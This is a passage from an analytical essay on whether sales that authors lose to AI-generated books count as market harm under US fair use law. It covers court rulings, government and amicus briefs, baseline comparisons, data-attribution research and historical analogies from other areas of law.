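In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Alsup rejected the claim that such competition is a harm under copyright law. The authors suing Anthropic had conceded that Claude gave the public no exact copies or infringing imitations of their books, but they complained that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, such as other accounts of the same events and other compelling fiction. Alsup assumed that it would, but said they might as well complain that training schoolchildren to write well would do the same. The Copyright Act, he wrote, "seeks to advance original works of authorship, not to protect authors against competition".

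He cited one decision for this, Sega v. Accolade (1992), a Ninth Circuit ruling from the line of console cases that Meta also invoked. The law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* points out that Accolade's compatible games competed with Sega's own. The appeals court welcomed the resulting "growth in creative expression".

Alsup did count other lost sales. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to the Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, and Alsup held that the pirated copies in its permanent library displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy". When Anthropic argued that one unsold book was too small a loss to consider, he replied that a judge must ask what would happen if courts excused the practice generally. Anthropic had also bought print books, scanned them and destroyed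 the originals. Alsup assumed that these scans replaced purchases of new digital copies, but he didn't count that loss because the Act doesn't reserve a change of format to authors. For him, a lost sale counted only if it came from taking something the Act reserves to authors, and the Act doesn't protect them from competition.

In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce works on a far larger scale. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the comparison "absurd" because of the speed and scale of generative AI and its ability to memorise and regurgitate works. Memorisation doesn't undermine Alsup's reasoning, since the authors had conceded that no infringing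 text reached the public. The Authors Guild's complaint that he ignored market saturation is not quite fair either, because he assumed that it would happen and held that it was irrelevant.

For the same reason, scale alone is a weak reply to him. Chhabria gave a better one, which was that Accolade's games, unlike a language model's romances, did not draw on the creative expression in what the company had copied. On this view, copyright still doesn't protect the Regency novelist from rivals in general, but a court may count the sales she loses to a rival that copied her expression in order to compete. Children also learn from other people's sentences, but reading a library book makes no copy, so the question of fair use doesn't arise.

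Opponents say the reply doesn't go far enough. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed in support of Anthropic in the dispute over song lyrics, argues that harm counts only if it comes from protected elements of a work. EFF relies on Google Books, where Judge Leval asked whether the snippets would satisfy a reader's interest in the protected part of the book. In EFF's view, a new song that shares only a style with an old one fails that test, even if it satisfies the same listener.

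Leval's test works well for his own example, the student who needed a date and had no use for the biographer's prose, but less well for someone who reads romances. She wants dialogue, characters and a plot, which are the kinds of thing copyright protects, but she doesn't mind whose they are. One could say that the generator satisfied her interest in expression, or only her interest in a genre. Google Books doesn't settle which is right.

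*Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, states the objection in its subtitle, "Competition Is Not Infringement". Both R Street and EFF cite Sony v. Universal, the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on home video recorders. The film studios had predicted ruin but ended up profiting from a new market in video rentals. The episode is a good reason to distrust early forecasts of collapse, but it is less relevant to dilution because a video recorder can't make a film.

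### Whether training answers for what the model writes

On 1 September 2026 the federal government sided with OpenAI in the litigation before Judge Stein. It isn't a party, but a federal statute lets it file statements of interest without permission, and Stein is free to ignore them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) warns that requiring licences for training would weaken American AI companies against foreign rivals and leave the field to the few that could afford to pay. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the Department called the dilution theory "deeply flawed" on the grounds that competition from works in the same genre is not harm in the relevant sense and that outputs are a separate use from training.

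The separate-use argument starts from Warhol, in which the Supreme Court told judges to examine the specific use that the owner says is infringing. The U.S. Department of Justice points out that the Second Circuit did this in Google Books, where it considered the search function, the snippets and the downloads for libraries separately. For a generator, the argument treats copying the Regency novel to train the model as one use and writing a new romance as another. The novelist can sue over the new romance if it copies anything protected, and otherwise it doesn't infringe. Either way, on this argument, a judge shouldn't count the lost sales against the training. The Department accepts that some outputs may not be transformative, as when a model reconstructs an original work and distributes it, but Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* notes that the Department doesn't want this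 to affect the ruling on training. Lee reads Warhol in much the same way.

The usual reply starts from the statute, which requires a judge to consider "the effect of the use upon the potential market", and that effect comes after the use. The training copies themselves can't take readers from anyone, because they sit on the developer's servers and nobody reads them. If a judge had to disregard everything the model later wrote, the only loss left to consider would be the unpaid licence fee, which both Alsup and Chhabria refused to count. Training could then never cause market harm, whatever the developer built the model for. The novelist sues over the copying and offers the 10,000 romances only as evidence of its effect.

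The U.S. Department of Justice also relies on outputs when they help its case. It calls training transformative because the finished model can translate text, edit emails and write skits, and it reminds Stein that he may consider the public benefits of copying under the fourth factor. Those benefits all come from using the model after training. In one of the Department's examples, a small publisher uses a model to illustrate an article, "which otherwise might require a photographer or license". The photographer loses a commission to an image that may copy nothing, and the Department counts this as a benefit of training. If a judge may count the publisher's saving as a benefit of training, it is hard to see why the photographer's loss should belong to a separate use.

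Four weeks later the Third Circuit decided Ross, and the result is hard to reconcile with a strict separation. The judges looked at what Ross meant to do with the training copies. Ross's product displayed no headnotes, so they would have found little harm in Westlaw's market if they had considered the copies apart from the product. Stein doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit, and Ross both made the training copies and sold the competing product, so the judges didn't have to consider third parties' choices.

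EFF raises that last point in the lyrics case. Anthropic copied lyrics to build a general-purpose text generator, and other people decide whether to write songs with it. EFF cites Sony to argue that what those people do is irrelevant to whether Anthropic's own use is fair. Sony is an odd case to cite for this, because the owners of the recorders did all the copying and the Court had to decide whether their use was fair. EFF's general point still has some force when a user, rather than the developer, chooses to flood a market, but it has none in the Regency example, where the company publishes the 10,000 novels itself.

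Sag agrees with most of the government's statement but thinks it separates training from outputs too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories with J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be artificial to insist that those stories reveal nothing about the copying behind them. Sag would analyse training and outputs separately but let a developer's conduct with outputs influence the ruling on training. His example involves infringing stories, so he can accept it and still reject dilution. But if a judge agrees that outputs can bear on training, opponents of dilution can't defeat the theory by separating the two, and they need to argue that lawful competition doesn't count as harm.

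### Control over genres and styles

Sag explains that the government also relied on Lee's work to argue that losing readers to another work in the same genre is no copyright injury, since a genre is "an uncopyrightable idea or method of expression". Lee's argument rests partly on the Constitution, which allows Congress to give authors exclusive rights in "their respective Writings". A genre such as the Regency romance is not any author's writing. He also thinks that a rule penalising people for producing new, non-infringing works raises a free speech problem.

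EFF argues that if a new song takes its love story or its sound from an old one but none of its protected expression, courts must leave any harm to the old song out of the analysis. It bases this example on Campbell. It also cites Yonay v. Paramount Pictures, a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision, for the point that a use is harmful only if it shares "substantial amounts of the original expression". Ninth Circuit rulings bind the judge in the lyrics case. In Yonay, the judges had to decide whether the sequel to *Top Gun* infringed a magazine article by taking its protected expression. In the training cases, the developer has already copied whole works, and the dispute is about what follows from that.

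Supporters can reply that the theory leaves every genre open. The rival novelist may write as many Regency romances as she likes, and a company may generate as many as it likes if it trains its generator on Jane Austen and other authors whose copyrights have expired, or on novels it has licensed. The Regency novelist has no claim against either, even if they take all her readers. She controls only the copying of her own book, a right copyright already gave her.

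This is correct but incomplete, because genre still affects the result. Suppose two companies copy the novel, one to build software that explains tax forms and the other to build a romance generator. Under the dilution theory, the first has a much better claim to fair use because the second company's product generates lawful books in a genre the novelist doesn't own. That difference is perhaps less strange than opponents suggest, since Warhol makes the purpose of copying important. The novelist's bargaining power is a more practical worry. Alsup accepted that training a model takes billions of words and that Anthropic reasonably needed a vast number of books. If nobody can build a good romance generator without copyrighted novels, the owners of those novels together decide whether machine-written romances exist. They have no such power if a generator trained on old and licensed books is nearly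 as good.

The worry is greater for a style, because a style may be particular to one person. No novelist can withhold the whole supply of Regency romances, but an illustrator might be the only source of pictures in her style. A rule that counts the sales she loses to imitations as harm comes close to giving her exclusive rights to the style. The Copyright Office endorsed such a rule, and this is probably the least defensible part of its position.

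Authors Alliance made a related complaint about Ross, saying the decision got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, when there are only a few ways to express an idea, copyright protects none of them, because owning the words would mean owning the idea. A headnote states a point of law in a sentence or two, and critics think that protecting thousands of them gives Thomson Reuters some control over the law. Critics of dilution raise the same worry about entire categories of writing.

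### A writing school, a search engine and an imitator

Opponents also doubt that courts could confine the rule to AI. Sag reports that the government used the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The government suggested that under Chhabria's reasoning, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published, because her books competed with his.

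The example of Didion typing out Hemingway's stories is well chosen because typing out a story makes a copy of it, so she would have needed a defence such as fair use. But the suggestion that she would have owed money for each book she later wrote goes too far, because those books wouldn't infringe anything under the dilution theory. Their effect on Hemingway's sales would be one consideration in deciding whether the typing was fair, and a very small one compared with her purpose, private study.

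A writing school is a harder case. Suppose a school photocopies the Regency novel for forty students without permission, and the publisher sues. A judge applying the traditional test would ask how many copies of the novel the school and its students would otherwise have bought. Under the dilution theory, the judge should also consider the romances the students go on to write and the readers those romances take from the novelist. Chhabria would answer that forty students can't take enough readers to matter. That is likely true of most schools, but the theory still implies that the better a school teaches its students, the weaker its claim to fair use. If a school's graduates dominated the genre, the publisher might use their success as evidence against the school. Few people would want that result, so supporters of the theory need a way to exclude it that doesn't depend on the numbers being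 small.

Search engines are an easier case. A search engine copies the novel to index it, and a reader who searches for the book may end up buying another one. But the other book would have appeared in the results even if the engine hadn't indexed the novel, so a judge can't attribute the lost sale to the copying. The analysis changes if the engine writes its own answer from the pages it has copied. EFF says that the Association of American Publishers wants to stop AI summaries from competing with its members' work. EFF objects that blind and partially sighted people often find the summaries easier to use than the original websites.

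A prolific human imitator who buys every Regency romance in print and publishes thirty of her own each year has copied nothing, so a court never reaches the question of fair use. If she downloads the novels from a pirate site instead, she is liable for the downloads under Alsup's reasoning, and her thirty books would make little practical difference to the result.

The rule therefore reaches beyond AI, mainly to people who make unauthorised copies to learn. Courts could exclude the school and Didion by counting only works that the defendant's own system composes. That would be a sensible limit, and Chhabria came close to it when he distinguished language models from earlier digital tools. But the statute contains no such limit, and a judge who adopted it would be making policy.

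### Who should decide

The government told Stein that Chhabria wrote about dilution "without the benefit of briefing" and that the passage was dicta, meaning his result didn't require it. Lee had also told the Senate in 2025 that it was dicta, and added that the Supreme Court has advised judges in technology cases to answer no more than they must. He criticised Alsup's discussion of pirated books on the same ground.

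The complaint about briefing is only partly right. The thirteen authors barely argued dilution, but Chhabria recorded that Meta's lawyers had opposed the theory at a hearing and that a group of law professors had opposed it in a brief. They argued that an output can cause relevant harm only if it infringes, and he rejected that argument. He still lacked a developed case for dilution and evidence about the plaintiffs' own sales.

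Both sides have since briefed the question heavily. In the Ross appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and its allies, including the Writers Guild of America West, listed dilution as a concrete harm alongside direct substitution and the loss of licensing markets. In its brief in the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance puts more weight on the market for training licences, perhaps because an owner who can recover an unpaid fee doesn't have to prove what happened to her sales. It also argues that earlier fair use decisions may be instructive but don't decide new cases. Owners can use that argument against Google Books, but defendants can equally use it to ask a court to disregard Kadrey.

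Sag reports that the government also attacked the Copyright Office's support for dilution, calling its reasoning "threadbare" in a footnote. The government added that courts owe the Office no deference since Loper Bright, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Under that decision, courts owe no deference to the Justice Department's reading either.

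EFF would leave this question to Congress, which the Constitution charges with making new rules for new technologies. It cites the camera, which portrait painters feared because it could make thousands of images while they painted one. Portraiture later revived, and painters earned extra money by selling photographic reproductions of their work. EFF thinks Congress should judge whether AI will follow the same course.

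Congress has told judges to consider market effects, and it didn't say that only infringing works can cause them. A congressional committee said in its report on the Copyright Act that it had no wish to freeze fair use "during a period of rapid technological change". The U.S. Department of Justice quotes that passage in its statement. It also describes a March 2026 White House plan that encourages Congress to consider collective licensing but suggests that the legislation should not address when a licence is required. If Congress takes that advice, the question will stay with the courts. In Ross, Montgomery-Reeves treated this as normal work for judges, observing that new technology is "often at the forefront of our copyright cases".

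### Difference of kind or degree

Most replies to these objections eventually appeal to scale. The four ways in which the Regency novelist might lose 2,000 sales help test that appeal. The pirated copies would count as harm even if she lost only two sales to them. Sales lost because the parody puts readers off don't count, even if she loses all her sales that way. The rival may take every reader she has and owe her nothing. The size of the loss doesn't decide whether it counts in any of these cases, although it may affect how heavily a judge weighs it.

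It would be strange if scale alone made competition from an AI generator count as harm. On Chhabria's reading of the older cases it doesn't, and scale is only a difference of degree. But that reading commits him, at least in principle, to also counting competition from romances written by the photocopying school's graduates as harm.

Suppose a company trains a generator on a writer's romance novel and publishes only one novel from it. Under the Harper & Row rule, a judge must consider what would happen if the conduct became widespread. If every developer did the same, the writer might face thousands of competing romances. The number of novels that one defendant publishes therefore matters less than it first appears.

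Without copying, the number of competing books doesn't help the novelist's case. If the rival hired 500 ghostwriters who bought and read every Regency romance in print and then published 10,000 of their own, she could lose the same readers to the same number of books. Nobody in this debate thinks she would have a claim.

Chhabria's concern with incentives is the best basis for arguing that the generator differs in kind from a human rival, since the number of books it produces can't establish that alone. Readers who leave the novelist for her rival still reward a person for writing Regency romances, while those who leave for the generator pay a company. If machine-written romances become cheap and good enough, that reward could disappear for everyone who writes in the genre, which doesn't usually happen when authors compete with each other.

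EFF would answer that people are still writing the books. Users choose an idea, write prompts and revise until they get what they want, and EFF says the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works made this way. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) quotes the government's statement, which likewise refers to "the fact that human beings use LLMs to create". If a person shaped each of the 10,000 romances, the generator is much like the rival, only faster. But if the company gave one instruction and published whatever came out, nobody received the reward copyright is meant to offer.

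A further difficulty for the incentive argument is that a good enough generator could remove the reward for writing romances just as completely if it were trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels. A romance novelist would then have nobody to sue, because the developer never copied her book.

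## How much of the loss the copying caused

Suppose a judge accepts that sales lost to non-infringing books can count against fair use. The judge must still decide how much of an author's loss came from the copying. That means comparing what happened with an imagined world in which the developer acted differently, which economists call a baseline. Three baselines are plausible for a generator:

- the no-generator baseline, in which nobody built the generator at all;
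- the permitted-text baseline, in which the developer trained it only on licensed and public-domain works;
- the one-book baseline, in which the developer trained it on everything it really used except this author's book.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a romance writer with modest sales loses $200 a year to generated novels. If the developer had used only permitted text, the generated novels would have been a little worse and would have cost her $160. If it had left out only her book, they would have been practically the same.

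| Baseline | Her yearly loss in that world | Loss caused by the developer's conduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | $0 | $200 | The whole loss counts |
| Permitted text | $160 | $40 | A fifth of it counts |
| One book left out | Just under $200 | A hundredth of a cent | Practically nothing counts |

Measuring her loss against the no-generator baseline blames the developer for something it was free to do. Anyone may build a machine that writes romances, so $160 of her loss comes from lawful competition even if the dilution theory is right. The $200 figure would be correct only if nobody could build a competitive generator without unlicensed books.

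The one-book baseline has the opposite fault. A developer could tell each of 100,000 novelists that her book made no difference and owe none of them anything, even though their books together improved its product.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California chose something close to the permitted-text baseline. He compared the actual market with one in which developers hadn't trained LLMs on copyrighted books, rather than with "a world with no LLMs." He allowed that a model trained only on public-domain works might still produce large numbers of competing books quickly. But he saw plenty of evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts, and he presumed that a public-domain model would perform less well. Developers who argue that they needed the books are therefore also attributing more of the competition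 to the copying.

Chhabria's wording was less clear when he listed what the plaintiffs had failed to prove. He compared a world in which developers can copy "those books" with one in which they can't, and "those books" refers to the plaintiffs' own. Read literally, this is the one-book baseline with thirteen authors instead of one, and a defendant could use it to argue that the difference between the two worlds is negligible. The rest of the opinion suggests he meant copyrighted books in general.

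A harder problem is that Chhabria expected developers who lost in court to buy licences. If they had licensed all the same novels, they would have built the same generator, and the romance writer would still have lost $200 in sales. On that view, the copying cost her only a licence fee, which Chhabria refused to count. The $40 figure is right only if developers would have gone without many of the books because the owners refused or asked too much. How many books they would have gone without depends on how negotiations that never took place would have turned out.

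### Models trained on permitted text

Sales data alone can't show what the difference between the $160 and the $200 would be. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports patterns consistent with each book earning less once substitutable books crowd its market, which is evidence about the whole loss. Working out how much of that loss the copying caused requires finding out what a generator could do without the unlicensed works.

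The largest public attempt is by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, from 30 sources including research papers, computer code, court decisions and government documents. They trained two models on it, both called Comma and each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One learned from 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other from 2 trillion. On more than half of the tests, the 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget that had learned from unlicensed text. It did well on academic knowledge and coding but worse on two tests of everyday common sense, possibly because few people put an open licence on a personal blog or hobby page.

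These results show that permitted text can produce a competent general model, which supports a developer's argument that most of the competition would have come anyway. But the models Comma was compared with included Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which date from 2023 and are far weaker than the models people now use to write books. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests, though Kandpal and colleagues say they can't make a reliable comparison with a model that had so much more training. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a smaller model trained on the same collection. It was the best open model of its size on the tests used, which is encouraging for permitted text, but at 1.8 billion parameters it is weak evidence about the largest systems.

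The tests also didn't include writing fiction. Most of the books in the Common Pile are old, since American copyright had expired only on those published before 1929. The collection therefore includes Jane Austen's novels but very few modern romances. However, a developer limited to permitted text could buy licences for recent novels, so Comma is better seen as a minimum for the permitted-text baseline.

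de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment closer to the comparison a court needs. Norway's government had asked for evidence to help it design a compensation scheme for authors, and the National Library had digitised almost every book in Norwegian. The researchers trained one model on about 40 billion words that excluded publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, and another on 82 billion words that included them. Both had 7 billion parameters and trained for the same number of steps. Adding the publishers' material raised scores by 6.73% on average.

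The gain came mostly from news and nonfiction. When the researchers gave the first model extra training on newspapers alone, its scores rose by 6.37%, but training on fiction alone lowered them by 1.40%. The tests covered skills such as translation, summarising and answering questions, and fiction did make the model's writing more varied, so a developer would go too far in citing these scores to argue that novels contribute nothing. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and plot.

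The Norwegian experiment has two other limits. The larger collection had twice as many words, so some of the gain may come from the amount of text rather than anything special about published books. The gap also nearly disappeared when both models started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. Mistral may have already learned enough from other text, or its developer may have trained it on similar copyrighted books. If a developer starts from someone else's model without knowing what it was trained on, a test with and without copyrighted works can't show what those works contributed.

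Research on Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used, also raises the problem of what to measure. In *Stacked from One* (2026), models trained without Books3 were worse at predicting text. Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj reported in 2025 that access to Books3 raised some models' performance by roughly 21–23% on a test of supplying a missing name in a passage from a book. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Matthew Sag attributes this result to a very narrow definition of performance. His objection is a good one here, because a model that knows a novel well enough to recall a character's name may still be unable to write another one that readers would buy.

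*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested a weaker restriction than training only on permitted text: it excluded web pages whose owners had told crawlers to stay away. This reduced performance only slightly at the scale a university can afford, and the effect on larger models remains unknown. The remaining pages included some whose owners had neither objected nor given permission, so the result overstates how well a model trained only on permitted text would perform.

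None of these experiments shows how much worse a permitted-text generator's romances would be, or how many readers would notice.

### Training on one author's books

The one-book baseline looks very different when a developer fine-tunes a finished model, meaning trains it further, on a single author's work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time. They compared short excerpts from the fine-tuned models with excerpts from models given only instructions and examples. Expert readers preferred human writing to the instructed models' excerpts, but they preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to human writing.

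For 24 of the 30 authors, readers preferred the machine's writing on quality more often after fine-tuning. The change ranged from a fall of 14.1 percentage points to a rise of 46.1, and it had no clear relationship to how much the author had written. Fine-tuning and producing enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author. For most of these authors, then, leaving out the author's books would have visibly changed the result. An author whose books a company used for fine-tuning has a much better argument about causation than one whose novel was among millions in the training data.

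Her legal position may be better too. Chhabria noted that training a model designed to write competing works could be less transformative than training a general one. But the experiment doesn't isolate the author's full contribution, because ChatGPT had probably already been trained on many copyrighted books, perhaps including hers. The excerpts written before fine-tuning therefore don't show what it could do without any training on her work.

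### Measuring the influence of one book

For general training, an author could try to prove her book's contribution through data attribution, a set of methods for estimating how a model would have behaved with different training data. The most direct method, leave-one-out retraining, is to train the model again without the book and compare the two versions. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cost makes this infeasible for large models.

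Most methods therefore estimate the effect without retraining. Give each work *i* in the training data a weight *wᵢ*, which is 1 if the developer uses it normally and 0 if the developer leaves it out. Let *f*(*w*) be some measurement of the finished model, such as how badly it predicts a chosen passage. The influence function, written ∂*f*/∂*wᵢ*, is the rate at which that measurement changes as the weight changes slightly. The estimated effect of removing the work is then

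*f*(without work *i*) − *f*(with every work) ≈ −∂*f*/∂*wᵢ*.

This assumes that the effect of a tiny change in weight can be extended in a straight line to complete removal. The derivative is also hard to calculate for a large model, so researchers usually approximate it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) warns that practical calculations can measure something other than the result of retraining the model.

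Another obstacle is that training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the data, so two models trained on identical works will differ. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that earlier methods could therefore predict only how a newly trained model would behave on average, whereas a plaintiff is suing over a particular model.

Ilyas and Engstrom deal with this by fixing the random choices and calculating the influence function exactly. They tested the method by removing random 1% portions of the training data and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. For a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, where 1 would be perfect, while existing methods did no better than guessing. However, the effect of removing 1% of a small collection is much easier to detect than the effect of removing one novel from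 trillions of tokens. A plaintiff would also need the developer's training data and settings to reproduce the original run.

A single item can have a real effect that is very hard to detect. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a set of 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models, 50 on the full set and 50 for each removal. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that single removals shifted a small model's average result, but the shift became visible only after a very large number of training runs. Attribution scores also vary from run to run, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging over repeated runs as common practice.

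Even a stable score may not mean what a court would want it to. Han and colleagues studied four music generators and found that each score mixes three kinds of influence:

score = influence on the whole model + influence on a group of similar outputs + influence on one output.

In every case, a meaningful part came from the first two. If a company paid royalties according to the raw scores, a few recordings would collect part of nearly every payment, whatever song a user had asked for. Earlier research linked this to unusual recordings and to ones the model predicts badly, and neither is an obvious reason to pay a musician more. A songwriter would need her recording's influence on a rival track to show that it helped produce that track, and its influence on the whole model to show that it improved the generator.

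Some faster methods discard the size of the effect. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) learns to rank training images by influence, but its ranking may not show how strong that influence was. A photographer could learn that her picture ranked first without learning whether it had much effect on the output. Scores can also be unreliable once money depends on them. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) show in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer's ordinary later training can lower authors' measured share while the model still writes in their style.

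Attribution scores measure changes in a model. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) states that the scores alone "do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation". To prove market harm, an expert would still have to show that fewer people would buy romances from a slightly worse generator, and that more people would then buy the plaintiff's.

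### When any one book is replaceable

Better measurement wouldn't help most individual plaintiffs, because the true effect of one book may be almost nothing. An expert witness for Meta estimated that a single book influenced benchmark performance by less than 0.06%, and said this was no different from noise.

In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) give a mathematical account of why this might happen. They propose that an output should count as infringing a work if the generator could not have produced the output without that work. If *C* is the collection of existing works and *g*(*C*) is everything the generator can make from them, the outputs that depend on work *c* are those in *g*(*C*) but not in *g*(*C* without *c*).

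Suppose a generator is trained on ten romances that differ only in how sad they are, from 1 to 10, and it can write anything between the happiest and the saddest. Removing the novel at 5 doesn't change what it can write, because the remaining novels still span the whole range. Removing the novel at 10 leaves it unable to write anything sadder than 9. Only the removal of a novel at one of the two ends changes what the generator can write.

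Liang and Lu prove that if highly unusual works are exponentially rare, the share of outputs that depend on any single work shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. If unusual works are more common, some outputs may go on depending on particular works indefinitely. Their criterion is a proposed infringement rule and doesn't measure lost sales, but it creates a problem for the dilution theory. Chhabria thought that typical romances were among the novels most exposed to generated competition, since readers will accept a similar book. That similarity also means a generator can probably do without any one of them, so the authors with the most to lose may have the weakest evidence that their own books mattered.

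The effects of copying each book also needn't add up to the effect of copying them all. Suppose the developer copied 100,000 unlicensed novels, and leaving out any one of them would save the romance writer a hundredth of a cent. Those savings total $10. Leaving out all 100,000 together would save her $40, because no similar novels would remain to take their place. A court that added up the books' separate effects would miss three-quarters of the loss.

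### Adding the copying together

The obvious way to avoid this result is to apply the Harper & Row rule, under which judges consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. The rule's effect depends on how the judge describes the conduct. If the judge describes it as copying this particular novel, her book would hardly matter even if every developer copied it. If the judge describes it as training on novels without permission, the judge can compare the real market with the permitted-text baseline and count the full $40.

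Chhabria preferred the broader description, since he weighed all the books that training on copyrighted works makes possible. This reading seems better because the rule exists to stop copiers from each excusing their own share. But this reading combines only the copying, and gives no reason to add the remaining $160.

The rule also leaves open how much one developer should pay. Several companies may have trained on the same novels, and some of the $40 may come from books written with other companies' models. American law partly avoids the problem, because the owner of a promptly registered work can choose statutory damages, usually at least $750 a work, instead of proving her losses. A plaintiff who needed to show the $40 to defeat a fair use defense might then recover many times that amount.

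A class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many, would help with the cost of proof. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes tests for memorised text that used more than a year of graphics-processor time to cover about 0.1% of the books in Books3. No midlist novelist could pay for such tests alone. If the class included every novelist whose books the developer copied, its experts could also study the effect of removing all those books from the training data together.

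The members of a class action must be in similar legal and factual positions, and authors often aren't. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models. From one version of Llama, the researchers could extract about 32% of *Things Fall Apart* but less than 1% of *The Water Dancer*. *Meta's Llama 3.1 Can Recall 42% of the First Harry Potter Book*, on Slashdot, notes that such differences could cast doubt on grouping thousands of authors in one lawsuit. Those results concern reproduced text. Market dilution would probably divide authors even more, because a romance writer and a memoirist face different competition.

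The largest settlement so far was reached without answering these questions. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books, and the settlement received final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The class members all objected to how Anthropic obtained their books, so they didn't need to agree on how many readers each had lost to AI-generated books.

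A dilution class would also have to decide how to divide the money. Dividing it according to lost sales would favour writers in crowded genres, even if their books contributed little to the model. If the Norwegian results hold elsewhere, dividing it according to contribution might favour newspapers, but this would depend on attribution methods that aren't yet reliable.

### The author whose book nobody copied

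A second hypothetical romance writer has the same sales and kind of readers, but no developer copied her novel, perhaps because it came out after training finished or wasn't in the pirate libraries. She also loses $200 a year to generated novels, $40 of it because of the unlicensed copying of other people's books.

The second writer has no claim, because nobody infringed her copyright. The first writer can sue, and under the broad reading of Harper & Row she can ask the judge to count her $40 loss. But her own book accounts for only a hundredth of a cent of that loss. Almost all of it, like the second writer's loss, comes from developers' use of other authors' novels.

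Supporters of the dilution theory can fairly reply that copyright has always left some injured people without a claim. If a website gives away a popular thriller, readers may stop buying other thrillers too, and their authors can't sue the website. But the writer whose thriller was pirated probably suffers most of the harm, so it makes sense for her to have the claim. The two romance writers, by contrast, suffer equally, and the law would give a claim only to the one whose book happened to be in the collection.

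The line is especially awkward for newcomers, who are less likely than established writers to have published anything before a developer copied works for training. A celebrated memoirist whose book is in the training data may have an infringement claim but no lost sales to support it.

The outcome of the first writer's lawsuit could still affect the second writer. If the developer responded by retraining its model on permitted text, both writers would recover $40 a year. If it instead bought licences and kept the same model, the first writer would receive a fee, but the second would keep losing $200 to the same novels.

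## How other areas of law treat losses from competition

In 1410, English judges rejected a claim similar to that of the second romance writer, who loses $200 a year to generated novels and has nobody to sue. Other areas of law do act on some losses from competition, but most require something besides the loss, and they differ on whether sellers who each lost a little can combine their losses.

| Body of law | Whose loss counts | What makes it wrongful | Do producers' losses add up? |
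|---|---|---|---|
| Common law of trade | A trader's | Interfering with the trade, as opposed to competing for it | No |
| Antitrust | A rival's or customer's, if it comes from weaker competition | A merger, agreement or practice that weakens competition | Judges look at the whole market, but each plaintiff proves its own loss |
| Misappropriation of news | A news gatherer's | A rival sells the fresh news without gathering it | An association may sue for its members |
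| Trademark dilution | The owner of a famous mark | A use that weakens the mark's distinctiveness or reputation | No |
| Anti-dumping | A whole domestic industry's | Foreign sellers charge less abroad than at home | Yes |
| Safeguards (temporary limits on imports) | A whole domestic industry's | Nothing, since a damaging surge in imports is enough | Yes |
| Three-step test (treaty limits on copyright exceptions) | The copyright owner's | An exception allows copying that conflicts with normal sales or unreasonably harms the author | Partly, since a tribunal can consider everything the exception allows |

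### Schools, mills and ducks

In 1410, two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened another school in the same town. According to Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval law reports, the masters had been charging 40 pence or two shillings a quarter for each child and could now get only 12 pence, a drop of at least half.

The schoolmasters lost anyway. Justice Hankford said that there can be damage without legal injury, or *damnum absque injuria*, a phrase that lawyers still use. He compared the schools to mills. A miller who loses profit because his neighbour builds a second mill has no claim, but he has one if the neighbour stops the water from reaching his wheel. Justice Hill added that the masters held only a temporary post, not property, and that it was virtuous, charitable and convenient for the people to have another qualified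 man teach their children.

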